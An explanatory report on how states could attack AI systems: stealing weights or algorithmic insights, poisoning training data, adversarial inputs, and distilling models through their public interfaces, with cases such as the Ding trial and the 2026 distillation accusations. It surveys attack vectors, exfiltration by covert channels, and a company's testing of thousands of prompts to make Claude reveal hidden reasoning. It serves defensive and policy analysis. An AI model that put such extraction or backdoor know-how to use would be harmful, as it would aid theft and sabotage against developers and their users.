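# State attackers and AI systems: the threats, the attacker's advantages, and how the risk is ranked

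## What is a state threat to an AI system?

A state threat to an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a government, or a group working for one, that has the means, the will, and the opportunity to attack it. The attacker can steal the AI model, copy its abilities, tamper with it during training, fool it in use, or shut down the machines that run it. Governments have long broken into one another's computers to steal secrets and disrupt whatever runs on them, and AI gives them new targets.

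An attacker can target any part of an AI system, not just the model. In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, Smith and Ingram (2025) of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States treat the model as one software component in a larger system of sensors, data stores and other machinery.

### The parts an attacker can reach

Much of the public work on state threats to AI systems concerns frontier models, which match or exceed the most capable models of their time. A frontier AI system has seven parts worth attacking.

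- Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Whoever holds them can run the model without its developer.
- Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design know-how that make models better or cheaper to train.
- Training data supply the examples from which the model learns.
- Software and hardware suppliers provide the code libraries, ready-made models and chips on which developers build.
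- Computing sites, mostly data centres, house the chips and feed them power and cooling.
- The interface is the chat window or programming connection through which users send requests and get answers.
- Staff design, run and repair all of this, and carry a good deal of the know-how in their heads.

Weights attract the most attention because they are expensive to produce but cheap to use, so a thief who has them avoids almost all of the total cost. The research organisation RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It uses an estimate that running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

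Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately, but a stolen algorithmic insight can improve every later model the thief trains, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to train any. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reports that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing needed for a fixed level of language-model performance about every eight months.

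### What an attack damages

Security engineers sort attacks by whether they compromise a system's secrecy, integrity (whether it still behaves as its makers intended) or availability (whether it runs at all).

| Property damaged | Attack | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Theft or leak of weights | One of Meta's language models leaked online in 2023 | RAND |
| Secrecy | Theft through a software supplier | In late 2022 attackers published a malicious package under the name of a component of PyTorch, a common AI toolkit; it collected users' files and account names and sent them out | Smith and Ingram |
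| Secrecy | Copying through the interface | An attacker queries a model over and over and rebuilds its functions from the answers | Smith and Ingram |
| Integrity | Data poisoning: planting material in the training data, here to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off | Researchers made a sign-reading model take a stop sign for a speed-limit sign whenever it carried a yellow square | Smith and Ingram |
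| Integrity | Adversarial example: an input altered so that the model misreads it | Noise too faint for people to notice turned a school bus into an "ostrich" | Smith and Ingram |
| Availability | Slowing or flooding | An intruder adds delays, or buries the operators in false alarms | Smith and Ingram |
| Availability | Disabling the computing | A saboteur cuts the power to the data centre that runs the model | Hypothetical |

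Neither source attributes any of the real cases here to a government, so the cases show that a method works but not that a state has used it.

The three properties are also connected. An attacker who knows a model's parameters can calculate exactly which small change to an image will fool it, whereas an outsider has to query the model repeatedly, so stealing a model can be the first step in deceiving it. Smith and Ingram add that for someone who has already broken into the network, an ordinary cyberattack on the AI component, such as editing the model, is often more practical than calculating a deceptive input. The academic literature on fooling models tends to overlook this.

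Attacks on AI are different from attacks that use AI. *Emerging Threats in the AI Era*, published by the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2021, lists five AI-related threats. In four of them, the attacker uses AI as a tool for propaganda, harvesting personal data, faster cyberattacks or biotechnology. Only "adversarial AI" targets the AI system itself. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gives a recent example of attackers using AI in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He writes that Anthropic shut down cyberattacks sponsored by the Chinese Communist Party that had tried to abuse its Claude models. The same hackers would have been attacking AI if they had tried to steal Claude's weights.

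### What marks out a state attacker

State attackers have more money than most other attackers. RAND collected some public indications of the scale: the US Department of Defense allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020, North Korea allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million, and a director of the FBI implied that China has more than 175,000 hackers. These figures cover all hacking, and the share that involves AI is unknown, but even a small share would exceed what most criminal groups can raise.

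Patience may matter just as much. A criminal needs a payout, while an intelligence service can spend years on one target and use access it built up over decades. It can also use spies to bribe or blackmail an engineer, or get its own candidate hired. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted were most worried about algorithmic insights leaking through such human routes. They also rated many of these routes as feasible for weak attackers, since a careless employee may reveal information to anyone.

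States also have advantages that money does not readily buy. Their hackers have legal cover, because their own government will not arrest them for the work. A state can also intercept communications infrastructure, while a criminal usually has to break into one device at a time. RAND mostly assumes a foreign service working in secret, but warns that defense is much harder for a developer whose own country's intelligence services regularly use state power against domestic targets.

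State attackers include government employees and state-linked actors, which are contractors, companies or criminal groups that work for a government or with its knowledge. Using these groups gives a government access to their skills and lets it deny involvement. It also makes it harder to tell what resources were behind a given intrusion.

RAND avoids that difficulty by grading the operation, regardless of which country is behind it. Its operational capacity (OC) scale has five levels, and each describes roughly the greatest capability an operation of that class could have.

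| Step | People | Time | Money, up to | Typical attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hacker |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Professional hacker on a low-priority job |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major criminal group; also an insider, who has less money but real access |
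| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | State-sponsored group or foreign intelligence agency |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | $1 billion | The most capable states, on their top priorities |

A very rich criminal group could conceivably match the tenfold increase in budget from OC3 to OC4, but not the state resources that the definition adds at OC4, such as legal cover and intercepted communications. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, but OC5 operations only a handful of times. So a developer that interests a major power but isn't a top priority should expect OC4 operations.

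The scale simplifies a good deal, as RAND admits, because funding, skill and prior access do not always increase together. For example, a state that recruits an insider has OC3's access and OC4's resources. Still, the scale gives analysts a common vocabulary. RAND used it to score how feasible each method of attack is for each class of attacker and to set five matching levels of defence.

### Threat and risk

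Analysts usually call an attacker a threat only when three things are present together: capability (the attacker can carry out the attack), intent (the attacker wants to) and opportunity (the target has a weakness within reach). RAND built its estimates the same way, by asking experts how likely it was that the weakness existed, that the attacker could exploit it, and that the attacker would go ahead given the costs. NSCAI's shorter definition pairs an adversary's capability with a vulnerability that can lead to harm, and implies intent only through the word "adversary".

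A close ally with an excellent cyber service has the capability to attack and probably the opportunity, but few people worry about it because they see no hostile intent. However, intent can change faster than capability or opportunity, and outsiders can rarely observe it. This gives defenders a reason to plan mainly around what an attacker could do.

Risk adds the size of the damage:

risk = likelihood × consequence

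Suppose, with invented figures, that one kind of attack has a 10% chance each year of costing $50 million, and another has a 0.1% chance of costing $50 billion. The expected losses are $5 million and $50 million a year, so the less likely attack is the larger risk by a factor of ten. But nobody can measure a 0.1% chance of an attack that has never happened, and if the true chance is 0.01%, the two risks are equal.

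Likelihood also depends on how often the attacker tries. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then at least one of *n* independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 2% chance per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 87%. Real attempts are not independent, since defenders learn from the ones they catch, and no state directs a whole year's operations at one company. Even so, an attacker who can keep trying poses a greater risk than the low chance per attempt suggests.

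### How a breach becomes a national loss

A breach at an AI company is at first the company's problem, but it becomes a national one when something the country needs depends on the part that failed.

The US military's Maven Smart System is the best-documented case. The Pentagon started Maven in 2017 as a project for labelling drone imagery, and the software company Palantir later built it into a platform for command and targeting. Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, calls Maven the military's primary AI operating system and says the software used Claude. Amodei, whose company supplies Claude, said in a February 2026 statement that the Pentagon and other national security agencies were using it for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, among other things.

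In rough outline, Maven takes in data from more than 150 sources, such as satellites, drones, radar and intercepted signals. Computer-vision models, which are separate from Claude, detect and classify objects in the imagery. Another tool proposes a weapon for each target. People then select and approve the targets, a step Palantir insists on. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, about 20 people at one Army corps reportedly matched the targeting output of the 2,000-person cell the US used in the invasion of Iraq.

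US forces used the whole chain at scale in the 2026 war with Iran. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, as saying that Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Maven had about 50,000 users in January and over 100,000 by September. These figures come from officials praising their own programme, and the strike count doesn't show how many strikes hit the right target, but they are adequate evidence that US forces depend on Maven. If the software fails, a headquarters where 20 people do the work of 2,000 cannot immediately go back to the old method.

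Each kind of attack would do different damage here. An enemy that stole the models could study what they miss and hide its launchers accordingly. Corrupted models might mark the wrong building, or fail to mark the right one, while everything on the screen looked normal. An attack on the computing infrastructure would slow the war to the pace people could manage by hand.

Few suppliers, no ready substitute and slow detection make such dependence dangerous. The Pentagon unintentionally tested the supplier problem in 2026, when it fell out with Anthropic over the company's wish to limit the use of Claude in mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology (Harris and Cho, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*). More than six months later, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that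 about 90% of the classified work had moved to other vendors, and that Maven's share had moved "months ago". *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also reports that he called it a mistake for the Pentagon to have been "solely reliant on one model".

Michael was defending the break when he said so. Even so, the military did replace a frontier model, doing much of the work while fighting a war, so a substitute for the model itself existed. But it lost its supplier under about the easiest conditions possible. Anthropic had offered to keep its models available during a handover and rivals were eager for the business, whereas an attacker would give no notice or help.

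The courts then considered the same dependence. The Pentagon argued that lives could be lost if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, and in September 2026 a federal appeals court in Washington found that concern reasonable, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) recounts. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the judges gave weight to the fact that Anthropic had trained the model and could, in theory, push updates to it. Anthropic won a parallel case in California and has challenged the Washington ruling. Whatever the outcome, the point about updates also applies to foreign spies, because an intelligence service that got inside a developer would have the same ability to change the model.

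The War Department has since diversified its AI suppliers, partly to avoid being locked in to one vendor. *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names eight companies that are to deploy AI on the department's classified networks. This gives it fewer than eight independent alternatives, because the list includes a chip maker and several cloud companies as well as model developers, and models from different developers can share the same chips and data centres. The department's computing capacity is also limited. James Mazol, a senior research official, told Harper's conference audience that the department cannot train a model on classified data in commercial data centres.

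Maven itself, one layer up, seems to have fewer substitutes. Stanley said it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*), and the Marine Corps widened its access again from 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). Commanders can fall back on the older systems only if somebody has kept them running. The dependence is uneven, though, and losing the Pentagon's general-purpose AI platform would be a nuisance. One official told Vincent that he could not build agents on that platform, and that 20 minutes with Claude at home did the work of four hours on government systems.

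Slow detection may be the worst of the three, because it determines how long the damage lasts. RAND reports that most advanced intruders stay in a network for years before anyone discovers them. A backdoor in a model is even harder to notice, because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. Everyday use may never trigger it, so finding one takes deliberate testing. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 100 US national security practitioners, who agreed that the government lacks a dedicated, independent capacity to test AI systems. This is the practitioners' opinion, but they would be in a position to know.

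## How could a state steal a frontier model or the ideas behind it?

A state can steal a frontier model's weights, or it can steal the know-how and train its own model. To steal the weights, it has to break through several layers of defence and move a very large file out of a guarded network, but one engineer who talks too freely may be enough to give away an idea. Nobody has publicly confirmed that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights. In the best-documented theft of AI know-how, an employee stole it from Google.

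### Why weights are the prize

A model's weights are the product of the computing, data and research that went into training it. RAND cites an estimate that GPT-4 took thousands of GPU-years to train (a GPU-year is one AI chip running for a year) and a rumour that its training data exceeded 10 terabytes. A thief who has the weights doesn't have to repeat any of that work, and needs only the model's architecture (the plan of how its parts fit together) and enough chips to run it.

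Getting the architecture is unlikely to delay a thief for long. RAND considers it harder to protect than the weights, because it is a small piece of information that many engineers need to know. A thief might also be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

Stealing the weights also lets a state avoid the developer's safeguards. The developer can refuse or record requests made through its own interface, and it can cut off customers. It can't do any of this to a thief running a private copy, who can also retrain the model to remove any refusals that remain. Nor can the developer undo the theft, as it could with a stolen password by changing it.

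Developers can't keep the weights offline, because the model has to be running to answer customers at any hour. But the file is huge, which makes copying it easier to notice or block. Hardly anyone needs to read the whole file, since serving customers only requires the model to run, so a developer can keep the weights behind an interface that returns only answers.

### RAND's 38 attack vectors

RAND interviewed 32 experts and compiled 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways of attacking a target, that could help someone steal a model's weights. It included a vector if it found evidence of real use, if most of the experts who commented thought the vector immature but likely, or if several experts vouched for secret cases. A few entries therefore rest on testimony that outsiders can't check, but RAND says attackers have used the vast majority of the vectors.

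Most of the documented cases involve attacks on organisations outside AI. All the cases below come from RAND except the one for human intelligence, which comes from UPI's *Ex-GE employee sentenced for stealing trade secrets for China* (2023).

| Category | Vectors | What the attacker does | Documented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploits software flaws, from old ones the target never fixed to "zero-days", which the software's maker doesn't yet know about | The Stuxnet malware used at least four zero-days |
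| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricks staff, guesses passwords, finds exposed ones, or turns a little access into more | In 2015 attackers used deceptive emails to collect logins and took control of part of Ukraine's power grid |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Breaks or weakens the encryption and login checks themselves, or steals a secret they rely on | In 2011 a breach at DigiNotar, which issued the certificates that vouch for websites, exposed the Google accounts of hundreds of thousands of Iranians |
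| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finds a wrong setting, a forgotten copy or a weaker side entrance | In 2023 Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data through an access token that allowed too much |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Exploits or tampers with AI software, makes a model run code, or derives the model from its answers | Attackers used flaws in Ray, a framework common among AI companies, to compromise models and steal computing |
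| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Reaches computers that have no internet connection, picks up signals that equipment gives off, or taps communications | The security firm ESET found 17 families of malware that crossed such gaps on USB devices, all suspected of state links |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Plants devices, gets past locks or defeats protected hardware; at the extreme, sends armed men or an army | A thief took a US government employee's laptop with data on 17.5 million veterans and service members |
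| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Gets in through equipment, outside code or a vendor that holds information | The CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG and weakened the encryption devices it made |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribes or blackmails staff, places a candidate, or gains access through pressure on the organisation or with its approval | In 2022 a US court sentenced Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer, to 20 years for economic espionage |

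The categories overlap. RAND lists the stolen laptop under bypassing, because the laptop held a stray copy of the data, and Crypto AG under undermining access control. An armed break-in or a military takeover sounds far-fetched for a data centre in Virginia, but less so for one in a country with a hostile neighbour.

The experts were least sure about the AI-specific attacks. Each answer a model gives carries a little information about its weights, so in theory an attacker could work out the weights from enough answers. Researchers have already used this method, with ordinary customer access, to recover one component of several OpenAI models, the embedding matrix. The experts' views on whether anyone could extract a complete model ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible. Distillation, which trains a new model on the old one's outputs, copies the old model's abilities but not its weights.

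### How the vectors join up

Hardly any of these vectors would deliver the weights alone. RAND counts an attack as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if other attacks must follow. Broadly, the attacker has to gain a foothold inside, obtain the authority to read the weights, and get them out.

Real attackers already combine vectors this way. The people who breached LastPass, a company that stores customers' passwords, exploited a flaw in software on an employee's personal computer to install a program that recorded keystrokes. The password they captured let them into sensitive company material. The attackers who stole customer data from the retailer Target got in through its heating and air-conditioning contractor. A state could use a tampered supplier product, a stolen login and a recruited insider together against an AI developer. These belong to three different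 categories, so a developer that had completely blocked one would still be exposed to the others.

The size of the weights matters most when the attacker tries to get them out. If they take up 2 terabytes, copying them over a connection that carries 100 megabits a second takes just under two days. Covert channels, such as the speakers and internal cables that researchers have used to leak data from isolated computers, are far slower. At, say, one kilobit a second, the same file would take about 500 years.

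Many experts dismiss the idea of leaking whole models through such slow channels, but RAND warns that a thief could use one to steal the key that unlocks the weights. A 256-bit encryption key would get through in a quarter of a second. Isolation also fails by accident. One expert told RAND that networks classified Secret or Top Secret, which are meant to be cut off from the internet, had about 300 unintended communications a year.

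A theft that requires several stages is harder to complete, but less so if the attacker has several methods for each stage. Suppose, using invented figures, that a theft has three stages and the thief has one method for each, with a 20% chance of success. The whole theft then succeeds 0.8% of the time. With three independent methods at each stage, each with the same 20% chance, the thief has a 49% chance of passing a stage and about a 12% chance of passing all three. As with repeated attempts, the methods are not fully independent in practice, but the example shows why RAND wants defences to be varied and why an attacker with many methods is much more dangerous than one with a single good method.

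### Ideas are easier to carry

A thief who wants an algorithmic insight can often skip most of this chain. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied RAND's nine categories to insights and identified 44 vectors. Most carry over from the weights study, and six are new:

- drawing information out of staff in conversation
- exploiting what former employees know
- watching or listening from outside the building
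- watching or listening from inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- poisoning training data so that a finished model gives insights away.

The balance between the categories also changes. The first four in the table above, which cover conventional hacking, shrink from 15 vectors to 10, while human intelligence, physical access and nontrivial access to data or networks grow from 15 to 25. Some of this may only reflect how finely the researchers divided each category, but it fits what they say about the target. A camera pointed at a whiteboard might capture an entire insight but is nearly useless for stealing weights.

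| | Weights | Algorithmic insights |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Terabytes | From a few sentences to tens of thousands of lines of code |
| Location | Servers that the developer can list and guard | Code, documents, messages, screens and people's heads |
| People who need access | Few need to read the file itself | Often many researchers and engineers |
| What the thief needs afterwards | Chips to run the model | Chips, data and engineers to train one |
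| What might reveal the theft | A very large outgoing transfer | Often nothing |

An insight's value has little to do with how hard it is to steal. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is a compact idea. Participants in the researchers' workshop said that an insight of that kind could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A custom training pipeline, by contrast, can run to tens of thousands of lines of code, too much for anyone to memorize.

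Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, as an example of an insight worth stealing. Someone who stole it before it was published could have made every language model they trained afterwards much more useful.

In the past, the computing needed to reach a given level of AI performance has halved every eight months. At that rate, a state two years behind in technique needs eight times as much computing to match the leader. Closing that gap by theft would greatly help a country short of advanced chips. The eightfold saving is an upper limit, though, because developers publish many of their methods and rivals rediscover others, so a thief gains only what is still secret.

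The 20 experts in the study worried most about human routes, and rated these and other non-technical routes as highly feasible at every attacker level from OC1 to OC5. The researchers converted the experts' yes-or-no judgements to a five-point scale, so a high score means that most of the experts thought a route would work. It is weaker evidence of how often the route would succeed.

An engineer can give away an insight in a conference talk or over dinner. Researchers also work in homes, hotels and shared offices, where strangers can see their screens or take their devices. A company's own coding assistant, if it can read the entire codebase, may also reveal a restricted technique to an employee who isn't cleared to see it.

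Former employees are an especially difficult case because a company can't erase the years of useful experience an engineer takes to a foreign competitor. It isn't always clear which knowledge is general skill and which is a trade secret, so prosecutors have a much easier time when the engineer also takes files.

### The Ding case

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal Google Cloud account, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the material to his own computer.

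The files described Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, and a custom network card. The Justice Department's list contains no model weights, so nobody could have run Google's models with these files. A competitor might have used them to build better data centres for training its own models.

By around June 2022, while he was copying Google's files, Ding was discussing the post of chief technology officer at a Chinese start-up. In 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, and told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports a prosecution claim that he had an intern use his Google badge while he was in China, so that he would seem to be at the office. Ding did not need zero-days or a team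 of hackers, because he abused access that Google had given him.

Prosecutors charged the former Google engineer with seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage also requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted him on all 14 counts. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions for lack of evidence and upheld the seven for stealing trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

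Timing seems to have mattered a great deal. Mint quotes the judge's finding that the evidence did not show Ding knew or intended, between May 2022 and April 2023, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. One of the clearest signs of a state connection came later, in late 2023, when Ding applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai and wrote that he planned to help China reach an international level in computing infrastructure. The Justice Department also maintained that he meant to benefit two entities controlled by the Chinese government.

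On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day in prison. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the judge considered the standard range of zero to six months too lenient. The government is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, according to AP's *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

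No court has found that China directed the theft. The jury's original verdict did not establish this either, because a thief can commit economic espionage on his own initiative if he means or expects a foreign government to benefit. On the public evidence, Ding looks like an entrepreneur who stole from his employer to start a business and hoped for state support. That would make him an insider, which RAND places in OC3, rather than a state attacker, though a state could still have benefited from the theft.

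The US government has also pursued the case outside the courts. On 19 October 2026 the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the start-up incubator MiraclePlus and three firms linked to it. The department says MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that MiraclePlus denies having invested. China's commerce ministry says the country's AI progress has nothing to do with stolen secrets. The sanctions add little evidence that a state was involved, because the department's stated ground is that Zhisuan took part in, or benefited from, the theft of trade secrets, and the department did not have to prove its claims at a trial first.

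Older cases outside AI show how much harder it is to prove a state's involvement than the theft itself. Xu's conviction is a clear example of state involvement because he was an intelligence officer. Prosecutors also accused Xiaoqing Zheng, a General Electric engineer, of taking turbine designs, and UPI reports that a senior Justice Department official called his case textbook economic espionage. But the jury convicted him only of conspiring to commit economic espionage, acquitted him on four other counts and could not agree on seven. Court records probably undercount state-directed thefts, and prosecutors' press releases may overstate the state's role in those that come to trial.

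### The public record of thefts and intrusions

The International AI Safety Report, an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. That still appears to be true in October 2026.

RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. It cites Meta's language model in 2023 and a model from the French developer Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. RAND attributes neither leak to a government, but both show that leaked weights can spread too widely to be recovered.

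Attackers have also broken into companies that develop AI or supply its chips. RAND cites a 2010 report that intruders at Google had been able to alter source code. Lapsus$, a loose group that included teenagers, later took source code from Microsoft and sensitive information from the chip maker Nvidia. Because such a group could get that far, the absence of known weight thefts does not prove that developers were secure. But source code is far smaller than a frontier model's weights, and many more employees need to read it, so these intrusions are more like stealing insights than stealing weights.

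The more likely a theft is to become public, the more reassuring it is that none is known. Suppose, with invented figures, that an analyst initially sees a 20% chance that some state has stolen a frontier model's weights. If 90% of such thefts would have become public by now, the analyst should lower that estimate to about 2%. If only 25% would have, the estimate should fall only to about 16%.

The lower disclosure rate is more realistic for a capable intelligence service. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A service can run a stolen model on its own computers and never mention it, and the developer may not have noticed the theft or may prefer to keep quiet. Criminals usually have to sell the weights or demand a ransom, and either would attract attention. The lack of publicly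 known thefts is therefore fairly good evidence that criminals haven't stolen a leading model's weights, but weak evidence that states haven't.

The absence of reported thefts could also have an innocent explanation. A state may have decided that a stolen model would become outdated too quickly to justify the risk, or that distillation and freely published models would give it enough. Outsiders can't distinguish either case from an undetected theft. The theft of ideas is even harder to detect, because a laboratory that has stolen a training technique can present the improved model as its own research, and sometimes another laboratory does have the same idea independently.

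## How can a model's abilities be copied through its public interface?

Distillation lets a company copy some of a model's abilities without breaking into the developer's systems. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In 2026 the technique caused a dispute between governments when American developers and agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on a huge scale, through accounts that the developers' terms prohibited.

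### How distillation works

The stronger model is the "teacher" and the weaker one is the "student". A company that wants to distil a model takes four steps:

1. It chooses a skill that the student lacks, such as repairing software, and collects tasks that call for it.
2. It sends the tasks to the teacher and saves the answers, along with the reasoning behind them if it can get it.
3. It filters the answers, for example by running code to see whether it works or by having another model score the text.
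4. It trains the student to predict the saved answers token by token, which makes the student likelier to handle similar tasks in a similar way.

A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other records, carried in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, describes a small example. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to train Alibaba's Qwen further. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is attractive because a company pays for an expensive query once and can train on the answer many times.

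The name "distillation" comes from a more exact technique that Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, in which the student learns to match the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token. If *p* is the teacher's probability for each token and *q* the student's, training minimises −Σ *p* log *q* over all tokens. A customer of a public interface normally sees only the token the teacher picked, so the student can minimise only −log *q* for that token. Averaged over enough samples, this gives the same result as the full sum, so in principle a copier can compensate for the hidden probabilities by collecting more samples.

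The teacher's reasoning is harder to get than its answers. Many developers hide the intermediate steps a model writes before it answers, or show only a summary, and a student learns much less from answers alone. Some companies have therefore looked for prompts that make the teacher reveal its reasoning. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that one company tested more than 12,000 such prompts on Claude. Most failed, but the company used the successful ones in a larger campaign. A teacher can also score the student's own attempts so that training can reward the better ones.

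The copier gets the teacher model's skills and habits, mostly in the areas the tasks covered, but not its architecture or the methods used to build it. The results are also unpredictable. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that researchers have seen many cases where training on a teacher's outputs unexpectedly made the student model worse.

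The teacher's safeguards generally don't carry over to the student. A student could learn to refuse dangerous requests if its training data included refusals, but a copier has little reason to collect any. Anthropic reports that distilling a frontier model can help a student develop dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects, because better general reasoning improves performance on almost everything. If so, blocking only the dangerous questions would be much less useful. But the finding comes from Anthropic's own research, and its report gives no experimental details.

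### The US government's accusation

On 8 September 2026, the US government formally accused six Chinese companies of distilling American AI models, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They said these companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, through millions of requests since at least late 2024. The agencies consider distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and assess that the Chinese government was likely aware of it.

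The agencies also called DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the true cost of the data that DeepSeek acquired by distillation. DeepSeek's apparently low costs had set off a debate in early 2025 about whether China had found a fundamentally better way to build AI. But the agencies didn't estimate the cost of the distilled data, so it's unclear whether the real total was slightly or many times higher.

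The agencies write that DeepSeek used GPT-5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, months after R1 came out. DeepSeek may have used the data for a later version, or the agencies may have mistakenly combined two lists. The error doesn't undermine the whole accusation, but it is a reason not to rely on any single detail in it.

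Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies largely went through resellers known as "transfer stations", which pool many accounts and disguise where requests come from. Some of those accounts use false identities or stolen payment details. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a grey market in which resellers also serve students, professors, programmers and hobbyists, at prices as much as 70% to 90% below the official ones. Some resellers sell logs of their customers' conversations to model makers, so a company can distil Claude without sending it any requests.

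### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) gives the most detailed published numbers. It attributes over 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could reach. The campaigns stood out because hundreds of accounts sent coordinated variations of the same narrow prompts.

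The September report contains much larger numbers.

| Company | Exchanges in the February disclosure | Exchanges in the September report | Period of the September figure | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million | May to July 2026 | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July 2026 | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 | 860,000 |
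| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure | | |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | Not named | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 | 20,000 |

Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. It also seems to have accelerated. Uren describes a June letter to US lawmakers in which Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. To pass 151 million by the end of July, Alibaba must have averaged at least 2.2 million a day over the next eight weeks, unless Anthropic later traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba.

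These counts come from Anthropic's own logs, which nobody outside the company can check, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. The counts are also a poor measure of how much training data those companies obtained. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected, and Alibaba also had Claude help build its internal tools. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as coming from its Kimi model. Moonshot saved at least some of the answers for training, but part of the benefit was a better product to show its customers.

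### How much of China's progress it explains

A US official told Reuters that the US government sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, telling Reuters that engineering, algorithms, data and model design also mattered. None of these sources is neutral, so the independent researchers' findings deserve more weight on this question.

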